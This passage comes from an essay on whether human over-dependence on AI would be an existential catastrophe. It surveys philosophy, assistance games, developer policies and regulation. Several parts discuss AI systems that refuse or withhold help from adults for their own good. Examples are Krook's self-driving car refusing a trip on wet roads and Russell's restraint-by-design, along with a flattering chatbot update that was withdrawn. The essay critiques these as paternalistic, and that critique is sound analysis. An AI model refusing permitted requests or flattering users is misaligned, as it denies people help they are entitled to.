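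### Slaves, pop stars and cautious cars

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes the boldest case for the fifth premise. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is far cleverer than people and acts in their interests. People who make their own decisions end up with worse careers, health and marriages than if they had followed the AGI's advice. They must choose between living worse but freely and obeying the AGI "as something of a slave". Krook argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy.

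Krook's main support is the example of the "happy slave". Slaveholders in the American South claimed that their slaves were happy, and Northern visitors who heard singing in the fields sometimes believed them. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. But Douglass showed that the slaveholders were wrong to call their slaves happy, so his testimony doesn't show what would be wrong with a dependence that did make people happy, which is the only kind the fifth premise is about.

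Krook also compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives someone else control over the life of a person it considers unable to manage. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father controlling her money and daily schedule. In 2021 she told a judge, "I just want my life back." Her case shows how miserable such control can be for someone who objects to it, but Russell's passengers don't object.

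Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. Even if the car had judged the risk correctly, many people would feel that it had wronged her, because the risk was hers to take. This suggests that they value deciding for themselves even when someone else would decide better. But people give up some autonomy whenever they take a job, and most think good pay can make up for the loss, so the example doesn't suggest that autonomy outweighs everything.

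Krook also defines a free person as someone not subject to another's arbitrary power. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. This is a strong objection to an AGI that runs everyone's lives, but a weaker one to Russell's obedient machines, whose owners can overrule them.

Russell shares the intuition behind the happy slave. When 80,000 Hours' interviewer suggested that conscious machines might be built to enjoy serving people, Russell said it didn't seem right, and that nobody would want humans to be given "happy drugs" to make them enjoy a life of service without freedom. He evidently thinks contentment can't make every kind of life acceptable, which fits an objective-list theory better than his usual appeal to what people want.

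### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, considers what would happen if it all went well. He imagines a "post-instrumental condition" in which nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton, in a review also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems.

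Under "shallow redundancy", machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a leisure culture, with education that prepares children for friendship, sport, art and conversation instead of employment. Under "deep redundancy", even self-improvement needs no effort. Tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep, and AI edits new knowledge directly into their brains, so nobody has a practical reason to go running or study Spanish.

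Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks life could be full of intense pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". Such challenges may not satisfy someone who wants her efforts to matter. According to a leading theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, but in deep utopia machines would produce everything of value. Bostrom answers that people could also find meaning by loving and appreciating what is good, and that they would have more to appreciate than anyone does now. Hammerton finds this plausible but points out that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a shortage of meaning against abundant pleasure.

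Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues for a life that at first looks much like the one he had warned against, in which people leave the production of useful things to machines and spend their time on family, friends and games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily overcoming unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Danaher adds that a game serves no larger purpose, although the skills and friendships it creates are real.

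Danaher gives three arguments for such a life. First, people flourish by mastering a craft, and a furniture maker who no longer has to sell chairs can concentrate on making good ones. Second, games leave room for spontaneous action among other people, which the political theorist Hannah Arendt ranked above the labour of staying alive. Third, idleness can make people freer, because someone who doesn't need a wage can ignore what employers and customers want from her. Danaher also answers the objection that people should still try to cure diseases and relieve suffering. He replies that they might have a duty to stand aside if machines did it better, just as a dangerous driver should let a safer car do the driving.

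Danaher and Bostrom mostly defend lives in which people have skills that nobody needs. Danaher's furniture maker has spent years learning her craft, and Bostrom's utopians have enhanced minds. Neither has much in common with a WALL-E passenger who can't get out of his chair. If Danaher and Bostrom are right, the fifth premise is false of capable people whom nobody needs, but it may still be true of incapable people. Which kind we became would depend on whether we took the trouble to learn difficult things for fun.

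### People who already live without working

Retired people are some evidence that a life without necessary work can go well. Many enjoy it, and few people would call a comfortable retirement a catastrophe. But some retirees may lose mental ability because they stopped working. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis reported in 2010 that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests in countries where more of that age group had retired. Later studies have disagreed about how large this effect is and whether it exists.

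Becoming rich by luck doesn't seem to ruin people's lives either. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But winners in a related study cut their earnings only modestly, so most were not living a life of leisure. Danaher cites basic-income trials in which recipients did not become idle, though, like the lottery winners, they lived among people with jobs, and they often knew that the payments would end.

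Inherited wealth is a closer comparison, because heirs may grow up never expecting to need a job. Charles Darwin lived on family money and spent eight years studying barnacles. The philosopher Bertrand Russell credited the leisured classes with nearly all of civilisation's advances. But he was counting the successes, and many other heirs achieved nothing notable.

These cases count against the idea that people need a job to have a purpose, but they are much weaker evidence about a civilisation that depends on AI. Retired people learned their skills while they still needed them, and Darwin had rivals, readers and questions that no machine could answer before he did.

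### Dependence without indignity

The claim that dependence is degrading also applies to people who already depend on others. Danaher says that children and people with severe disabilities show more of the characteristics of patients than of agents, though he adds in a note that not all disabilities reduce agency. If living as a patient is a disaster for civilisation, it is hard to see how it could be fine for these people.

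Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher, wrote about dependence in *Love's Labor* (1999). Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and needs constant care, and she takes great pleasure in music and in the people she loves. Kittay argued that philosophers had imagined society as an agreement between independent adults, leaving out people who can't live independently and those, mostly women, who look after them. Every adult was once a helpless child whom someone thought worth caring for. In Kittay's view, Sesha's worth does not depend on what she can do for herself.

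Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument in *Dependent Rational Animals*, also published in 1999. People depend on others in infancy, illness and old age, and an accident can make anyone dependent at any time. He thought a good life therefore needs virtues for receiving care as well as giving it, including honesty about how much one owes others.

Many disabled people also reject the assumption that needing help means lacking independence. Activists in the independent-living movement, which developed in Berkeley around 1970, defined independence as control over one's own life. A woman who employs an assistant to dress her is independent in this sense if she decides what to wear and when to get up.

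These arguments rule out some versions of the fifth premise. Russell can't say that people who depend on machines have less dignity, or that their lives are not worth living, without saying the same of Sesha. Relying on a chair, as the *WALL-E* passengers do, is no more shameful than relying on a wheelchair. He also can't treat every loss of a practical skill as a loss of autonomy.

But the arguments leave much of his worry unanswered. Someone can believe that disabled people have equal worth and still think that a head injury does harm. The activists wanted control over their own decisions, which people give up when they let an AI system decide for them. MacIntyre thought parents and teachers should help children become "independent practical reasoners", able to question their own desires and imagine different futures. A child whose AI did this for her might never learn to do it herself.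 He and Kittay were also writing about people who care for one another. If machines did all the caring, people would still receive help but would have far fewer chances to give it.

### Would it count as an existential catastrophe?

A future can be worse than it should be without being a catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023) uses "existential" in the philosophical sense: people would survive but lose some of what makes them human, such as making judgements and coming across things by chance. Researchers who study existential risk usually use the word for something more severe.

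In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described the worst outcomes as those that kill people or cripple them irreversibly, leaving them far less potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". The contented passengers in *WALL-E* don't fit this description, because they aspire to the life they have. In *Existential Risk* (2013), he instead referred to the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". That could include life on the cruise ship, but only if we can call a future undesirable when everyone in it is satisfied.

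The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a future can be a catastrophe even if most people want it. In *The Precipice* (2020), he counts as an existential catastrophe a world where civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". The EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, summarises his three types of permanent dystopia: undesired ones, which hardly anyone wants; enforced ones, which a few people impose on the rest; and desired ones, which most people want. Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines, without knowing that the machines can't feel anything.

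A comfortable, dependent humanity could be a desired dystopia, but its contented people would still be able to feel, so their world would have at least some value. Whether it would have too little depends on how much skill, knowledge and autonomy matter compared with comfort. As a rough, invented example, we can score lives out of 10 for comfort and for capability (skill, knowledge and autonomy combined), with w as the weight on capability.

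Value = (1 − w) × comfort + w × capability

| | Comfort | Capability | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 0.5 | Value if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life today | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Comfortable dependence | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Comfortable and capable | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A hedonist, who sets w at 0, would welcome dependence. Someone who gives both goods equal weight would find it slightly worse than life today, which doesn't sound like a catastrophe. But Bostrom and Ord compare a future with what humanity could have achieved, not with the present, and by that standard dependence falls well short even at equal weights. Only someone who puts nearly all the weight on capability would say a dependent future had little value.

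To count as a catastrophe, the loss must also be permanent. The passengers' children could still learn, just as the orphan monk can still walk out of the monastery, so humanity would be leaving its potential unused rather than destroying it. The loss would become permanent if nobody ever wanted to end their dependence, or if people lost both the knowledge and any means of recovering it. But machines that never fail could presumably keep teaching anyone who asked, so the knowledge would stay recoverable.

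Russell's comparison with nuclear war is therefore hard to defend on the assumptions he needs for his fifth premise. Almost everyone would rather be born on the cruise ship than among the survivors of a nuclear war. Those survivors might rebuild within centuries, so dependence could be the greater loss only if it lasted far longer than that and comfort made up for very little of what people had given up.

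## What could prevent over-dependence

Over-dependence on AI would be worth preventing even if it were less bad than nuclear war, particularly while the machines can still fail. Russell's first answer is to build machines that help people less than they could. He told 80,000 Hours that a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences, and that people prefer to keep their own abilities. A well-designed machine would therefore sometimes leave people to tie their own shoelaces, as a parent does once a child is old enough.

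### How a machine could learn when to stop helping

Russell and his colleagues express this idea mathematically as "assistance games". An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot. Both score by how well things turn out for the person, but only she knows what she wants. The robot starts with several guesses about her preferences, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches what she does. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction with four stop signs, where nobody is sure who goes first. A car that treats the encounter as an assistance game backs up slightly to show the other driver that it will wait.

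Helping less can be the best move in such a game. Suppose a man wants his dinner but would also like to become a good cook. If a robot cooks every night, he gets his dinner but doesn't learn to make it. If the robot estimates that he cares enough about learning, it will leave some of the cooking to him, without needing a separate rule about autonomy.

But his behaviour may mislead it. Suppose the robot begins by thinking it equally likely that he wants to learn and that he only wants to eat. It expects a man who only wants to eat to ask for dinner on 90 per cent of evenings, and a man who wants to learn to ask on 60 per cent, because he is often tired. If he asks five evenings in a row, the standard rule for updating probabilities gives

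Chance that he wants to learn = 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.9⁵) = 0.12

The robot is now 88 per cent sure that he only wants to eat, though he may be a keen learner who has had a hard week. If it had assumed that tiredness makes keen learners ask for dinner as often as everyone else, its estimate would have stayed at 50 per cent. Its conclusion depends on how weak-willed it assumes people are, which it cannot work out from the requests. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally that many combinations of preferences and irrationality fit the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest does not reliably identify the right one.

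Russell's partial reply is that behaviour includes much more than requests. He told 80,000 Hours that machines could also learn from conversation and from books, including novels, which often reveal why people act as they do. A man who complains that he still can't cook gives his robot useful evidence about what he wants. This helps people who regret their dependence but not those who are content with it, since they don't complain.

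A machine can also change what people want. In his book, Russell warns that this may be the easiest way to satisfy them, and he argues that social-media algorithms already make users' tastes more predictable so that they click more. A robot that cooked so well that its owner lost interest in cooking would also have changed what he wanted, perhaps by accident, and it would then conclude correctly that he did not want to learn.

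Russell tentatively suggests that machines learn which kinds of change people find acceptable. Many people welcome the ways travel might change them, partly because they can't predict what those changes will be. Years of effortless living, by contrast, predictably push people towards wanting more ease. A machine that had learned this would have a reason to hold back early, while its owner still wanted to learn. But Russell accepts that any useful machine would change its owner's preferences to some extent.

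### Refusing an adult

A machine that refuses to help an adult for her own good is paternalistic, and it restricts the autonomy it is supposed to protect. Krook's self-driving car wronged its owner in this way when it would not take her to a party on wet roads. Parents can overrule a young child because the child cannot yet judge what is good for her, but an adult who asks for help with her tax return has usually decided that she has better things to do.

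Russell recognizes the problem in *Human Compatible*, where he asks whether superior machines will treat humanity like a child forever. He suspects not, partly because children cannot switch their parents off.

The off switch that protects people from an overbearing machine also lets them override one that wisely refuses to help. Russell expects people to overrule good machines that refuse, and they could also buy a rival that never does. A company that built restraint into its assistant might lose customers, who would become just as dependent on a competitor's assistant. Overruling the machine may even be sensible for each person, because one person's learning does little to preserve a civilisation's knowledge. Russell concludes that the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical".

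His book also tells a story that suggests a less paternalistic design, although he uses it for another purpose. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later pleas. A student could similarly tell her assistant in September to give her only hints until her exams, and it would then be enforcing a decision she had made herself. This works only for people who anticipate the temptation, and she could still open another chatbot. Such instructions should also expire, since AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, was still enforcing an order almost 700 years old.

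### What developers have tried

Anthropic uses a similar standard in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should simply supply it, but the situation changes if she has said she wants to improve. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support too.

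Anthropic clearly had the paternalism objection in mind. It tells Claude not to lecture or condescend to people and warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. It also accepts that people can depend on AI for information much as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the AI is reliable and they would trust it less if it stopped being reliable.

These standards are sensible for one person, but they would allow most of what worries Russell. A programmer might decide, after careful thought, that she never needs to learn debugging. If every other programmer decided the same, nobody could debug, even though each had endorsed the choice on reflection. A perfectly reliable AI system would also pass the test for healthy trust, even if its users forgot how to do everything it did for them. Anthropic does ask Claude to protect society's ability to think well, but its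 test for reliance applies to one person at a time. Anthropic also acknowledges that, although it uses the constitution in training, Claude's answers might not always live up to it.

OpenAI's rules deal more with emotional reliance than with users' skills. In October 2025, the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the published rules for its models. The section discourages responses that could make users more isolated or more emotionally reliant on the assistant. In August 2025, OpenAI had said that when someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the question through rather than simply answer it.

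In July 2025, OpenAI released a study mode that asks students questions and gives them hints before it gives answers. Anthropic and Google offer similar features. The experiments with guided tutors are good evidence that this kind of help can prevent the harm to learning. But a student at home, unlike the supervised pupils in the Turkish school, can turn study mode off in the middle of a problem.

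Another approach is to make people think before they see what the AI suggests. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, helped by a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. The study measured over-reliance during a single task, so it doesn't show whether such designs preserve skills over years.

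Participants also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which makes those designs harder to sell. OpenAI has faced this kind of pressure. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people, explaining that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. When it replaced its GPT-4o model in August, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. A company that sells subscriptions relies on renewals rather than on how long people spend with its chatbot, and people who can't manage without the chatbot will probably renew.

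Regulation could ease this pressure by applying the same rules to every company. Russell suggested to 80,000 Hours that governments should test algorithms before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. He wanted controlled trials of systems that recommend videos and news, to find out whether they made people more extreme, more depressed or unable to function without a game. A trial of an AI assistant could give it to some people for six months, then take it away and compare their unaided work with that of people who never had it. This would produce far better evidence than most of what exists now. But it would also keep a useful system from everyone else for half a year, and the developer might have replaced the system by the time the results arrived.

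### Rules that keep people in practice

Aviation has gone furthest in requiring people to practise what machines normally do. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It issued a binding rule later that year. Since March 2019, the rule has required American airline pilots to train in simulators for recovering from a full stall and for flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the situation that the crew of Air France 447 faced.

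The simulator studies support such practice, but they also suggest that practising hand-flying is not enough, since the 747 pilots had more trouble navigating and diagnosing faults than flying by hand. A pilot who steers by hand along a route the computer has chosen isn't practising either skill. Extra training mainly requires more simulator time, and passengers keep almost all the benefits of automation.

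Most of the proposals in medicine concern teaching. Raja-Elie Abdulnour and colleagues recommended in 2025 that supervisors question trainees who have used AI about their own diagnosis, the evidence for it and how they used the system. The programmers who learned most from AI did something similar for themselves, but there were only two of them, too few to show that it will work on a hospital ward.

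Requiring qualified doctors to work unaided does more harm, because some patients go without the AI's help. At Northside, the fictional hospital whose radiologists read one scan in five by themselves, about 20 of each month's 100 cancers fall in the unaided scans. The radiologists find 85 per cent of those instead of the 95 per cent they would find with the AI, so they miss two extra cancers a month. But Northside missed 295 fewer cancers than Southside after the AI supplier went bankrupt. The practice therefore prevents more missed cancers than it causes only if such a failure happens more often than about once every 12 years.

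Northside could do better by having each radiologist record her own reading before running the AI on the same scan. Patients would benefit from both readings, though this would take more of the radiologist's time. She might concentrate less if she knew the AI would catch her mistakes, so the hospital would still need to test her without it occasionally.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses over-reliance on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Suppliers must enable the people who oversee these systems to override them and to remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by face, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

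An experiment reported in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gives these measures only modest support. Warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a flight aid's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events that the aid failed to report. Two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. The European rule may work better because its two checkers must work separately, but neither can catch much if they have lost the skill to judge a match.

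Laws on companion chatbots mostly rely on reminders. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California has required similar reminders for minors since January 2026, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both states also require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, as they do in slot machines, but legislators removed that part. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules that would go further by forbidding companies to make dependence a design goal.

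The reminders barely inconvenience users, but there is little reason to think they reduce dependence. Most people who are attached to a chatbot already know that it is a program. The four-week ChatGPT trial can't show whether breaks would help, because people chose how long to talk. Restricting the features that create attachment looks more promising, since Kirk and her colleagues found that warmer versions of a chatbot caused slightly more sadness at parting without any clear benefit to health. Users who enjoy the warmth would lose some of it under such a rule.

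### Measuring what people can do

None of these rules would reveal whether a whole society was losing its abilities. Critch and Krueger propose tracking agreed measures such as attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory, social skills and physical health, so that people would notice a widespread decline. This would sacrifice almost none of AI's benefits, because everyone can keep using AI while researchers test a sample of people.

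The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already tests adults' literacy and numeracy in its Survey of Adult Skills. In the 2023 results, literacy had improved over the previous decade in only two participating countries, Finland and Denmark. Since most of that decade came before ChatGPT, a further fall would not prove that AI was the cause. Critch and Krueger recognised this difficulty in 2020, noting that most research on technology and health was observational and so a poor basis for policy. Governments could get better evidence by introducing AI tools first in randomly chosen schools or offices, and later testing everyone's skills without the tools.

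General tests would also miss the losses that could matter most. A country might have excellent literacy but only 50 people who could restart its power grid by hand. It would need to count those people too, and check that they could still do it.

### Making AI less accurate

Acemoglu and his colleagues derive a much more drastic policy from their model of knowledge collapse. According to MIT's summary, governments would first impose a moratorium on AI agents until people had rebuilt enough shared knowledge to be safe from collapse, and then permanently cap the accuracy of AI's recommendations.

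The invented figures used earlier to explain the model give an idea of the cost.

| | General knowledge good enough | Context-specific knowledge good enough | Both good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate AI, before the pause | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| Start of the pause | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| End of the pause | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Fairly accurate AI, under the cap | 85% | 80% | 68% |

Everyone is eventually better off, but people make far worse decisions when the pause begins because they lose the AI before they have regained their knowledge. Some might not live to see the benefit. A government that acted before knowledge had declined could impose the cap without a pause.

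The cap would also reduce the benefits of AI. In trials, AI helped doctors find adenomas in about 80 more patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. A cap that halved this benefit would leave about 40 of those patients undiagnosed even though a better system existed. To set the limit, a regulator would also need to know how strongly people cut back their learning in response to AI. Nobody has measured that for a real profession, and until somebody does, the cap is a useful theoretical result but a bad basis for law.

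MIT also describes the gentler option of pooling knowledge better through public forums, professional networks and open collections of information. In the model, this always makes people better off. For example, when a programmer fixes an unusual bug in a private chat, the AI company could offer to publish the solution. The main drawbacks would be some loss of privacy and the effort of checking what people share.

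### Practice as a public duty

A government could require unaided practice more widely, but the details matter. Huang and Vishnoi modelled a teacher who penalises students when she detects that AI did their work. If a is the AI's skill, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance of detection, then

Apparent shortfall of AI's work = (1 − q) × (1 − a)² + q × (1 − a)

With an AI skill of 0.8 and no detection, the shortfall is 0.04. If the teacher catches half of the AI's work, the shortfall rises to 0.12, which is enough to keep the worker in the earlier example, who delegated a fifth of her tasks, from ending up with no skill. But if the AI's skill is 1, both terms are zero, so there is no penalty. In another modelled measure, people cut back faster whenever AI does worse than they do. This also fails if the AI is perfect, because it never does worse. Measures that rely on people noticing AI's faults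 will stop working if those faults disappear.

Scheduled practice does not have this weakness, since it applies however good the AI is. It also doesn't have to involve everyone. Russell's third premise is about too few people having the knowledge to pass on, so a country could concentrate on essential services such as water, power and hospitals. If it needed 2,000 engineers who could run its waterworks by hand, and each spent one day in twenty practising, it would lose the work of 100 engineers. That is a small loss compared with slowing down AI for everyone. The practice would not help people outside those jobs who had stopped thinking for themselves.

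Russell wants to change those people too. He calls for a cultural movement towards "autonomy, agency, and ability", and compares it to a modern version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. This would mean engineering human preferences across the world, although earlier in the book he advises "extreme caution" about doing that. He adds that people may need superintelligent machines to help them strike the right balance, which would mean delegating part of the decision about how much to delegate.

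Spartan citizens trained hard all their lives, even though an enslaved population, the helots, farmed for them. Many historians think the citizens did so partly because they feared a helot revolt. If so, Sparta shows that people freed from ordinary work can stay disciplined when they have something to fear, so it offers little guidance for a society whose machines never rebel.

Gentler forms of persuasion would restrict freedom less. Russell mentions training in debate and critical thinking, and giving every high-school student the chance to live in two other cultures for a few months each. People would give up some leisure, though those who enjoyed learning might not mind. The popularity of chess suggests that people will work hard at a skill no one needs if others admire it. Sewage treatment seems less likely to attract such admiration, unless the people who practised it were known to be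 a real reserve for emergencies. Britain's lifeboat crews are mostly volunteers who train regularly, and their towns honour them because they may be needed one day.
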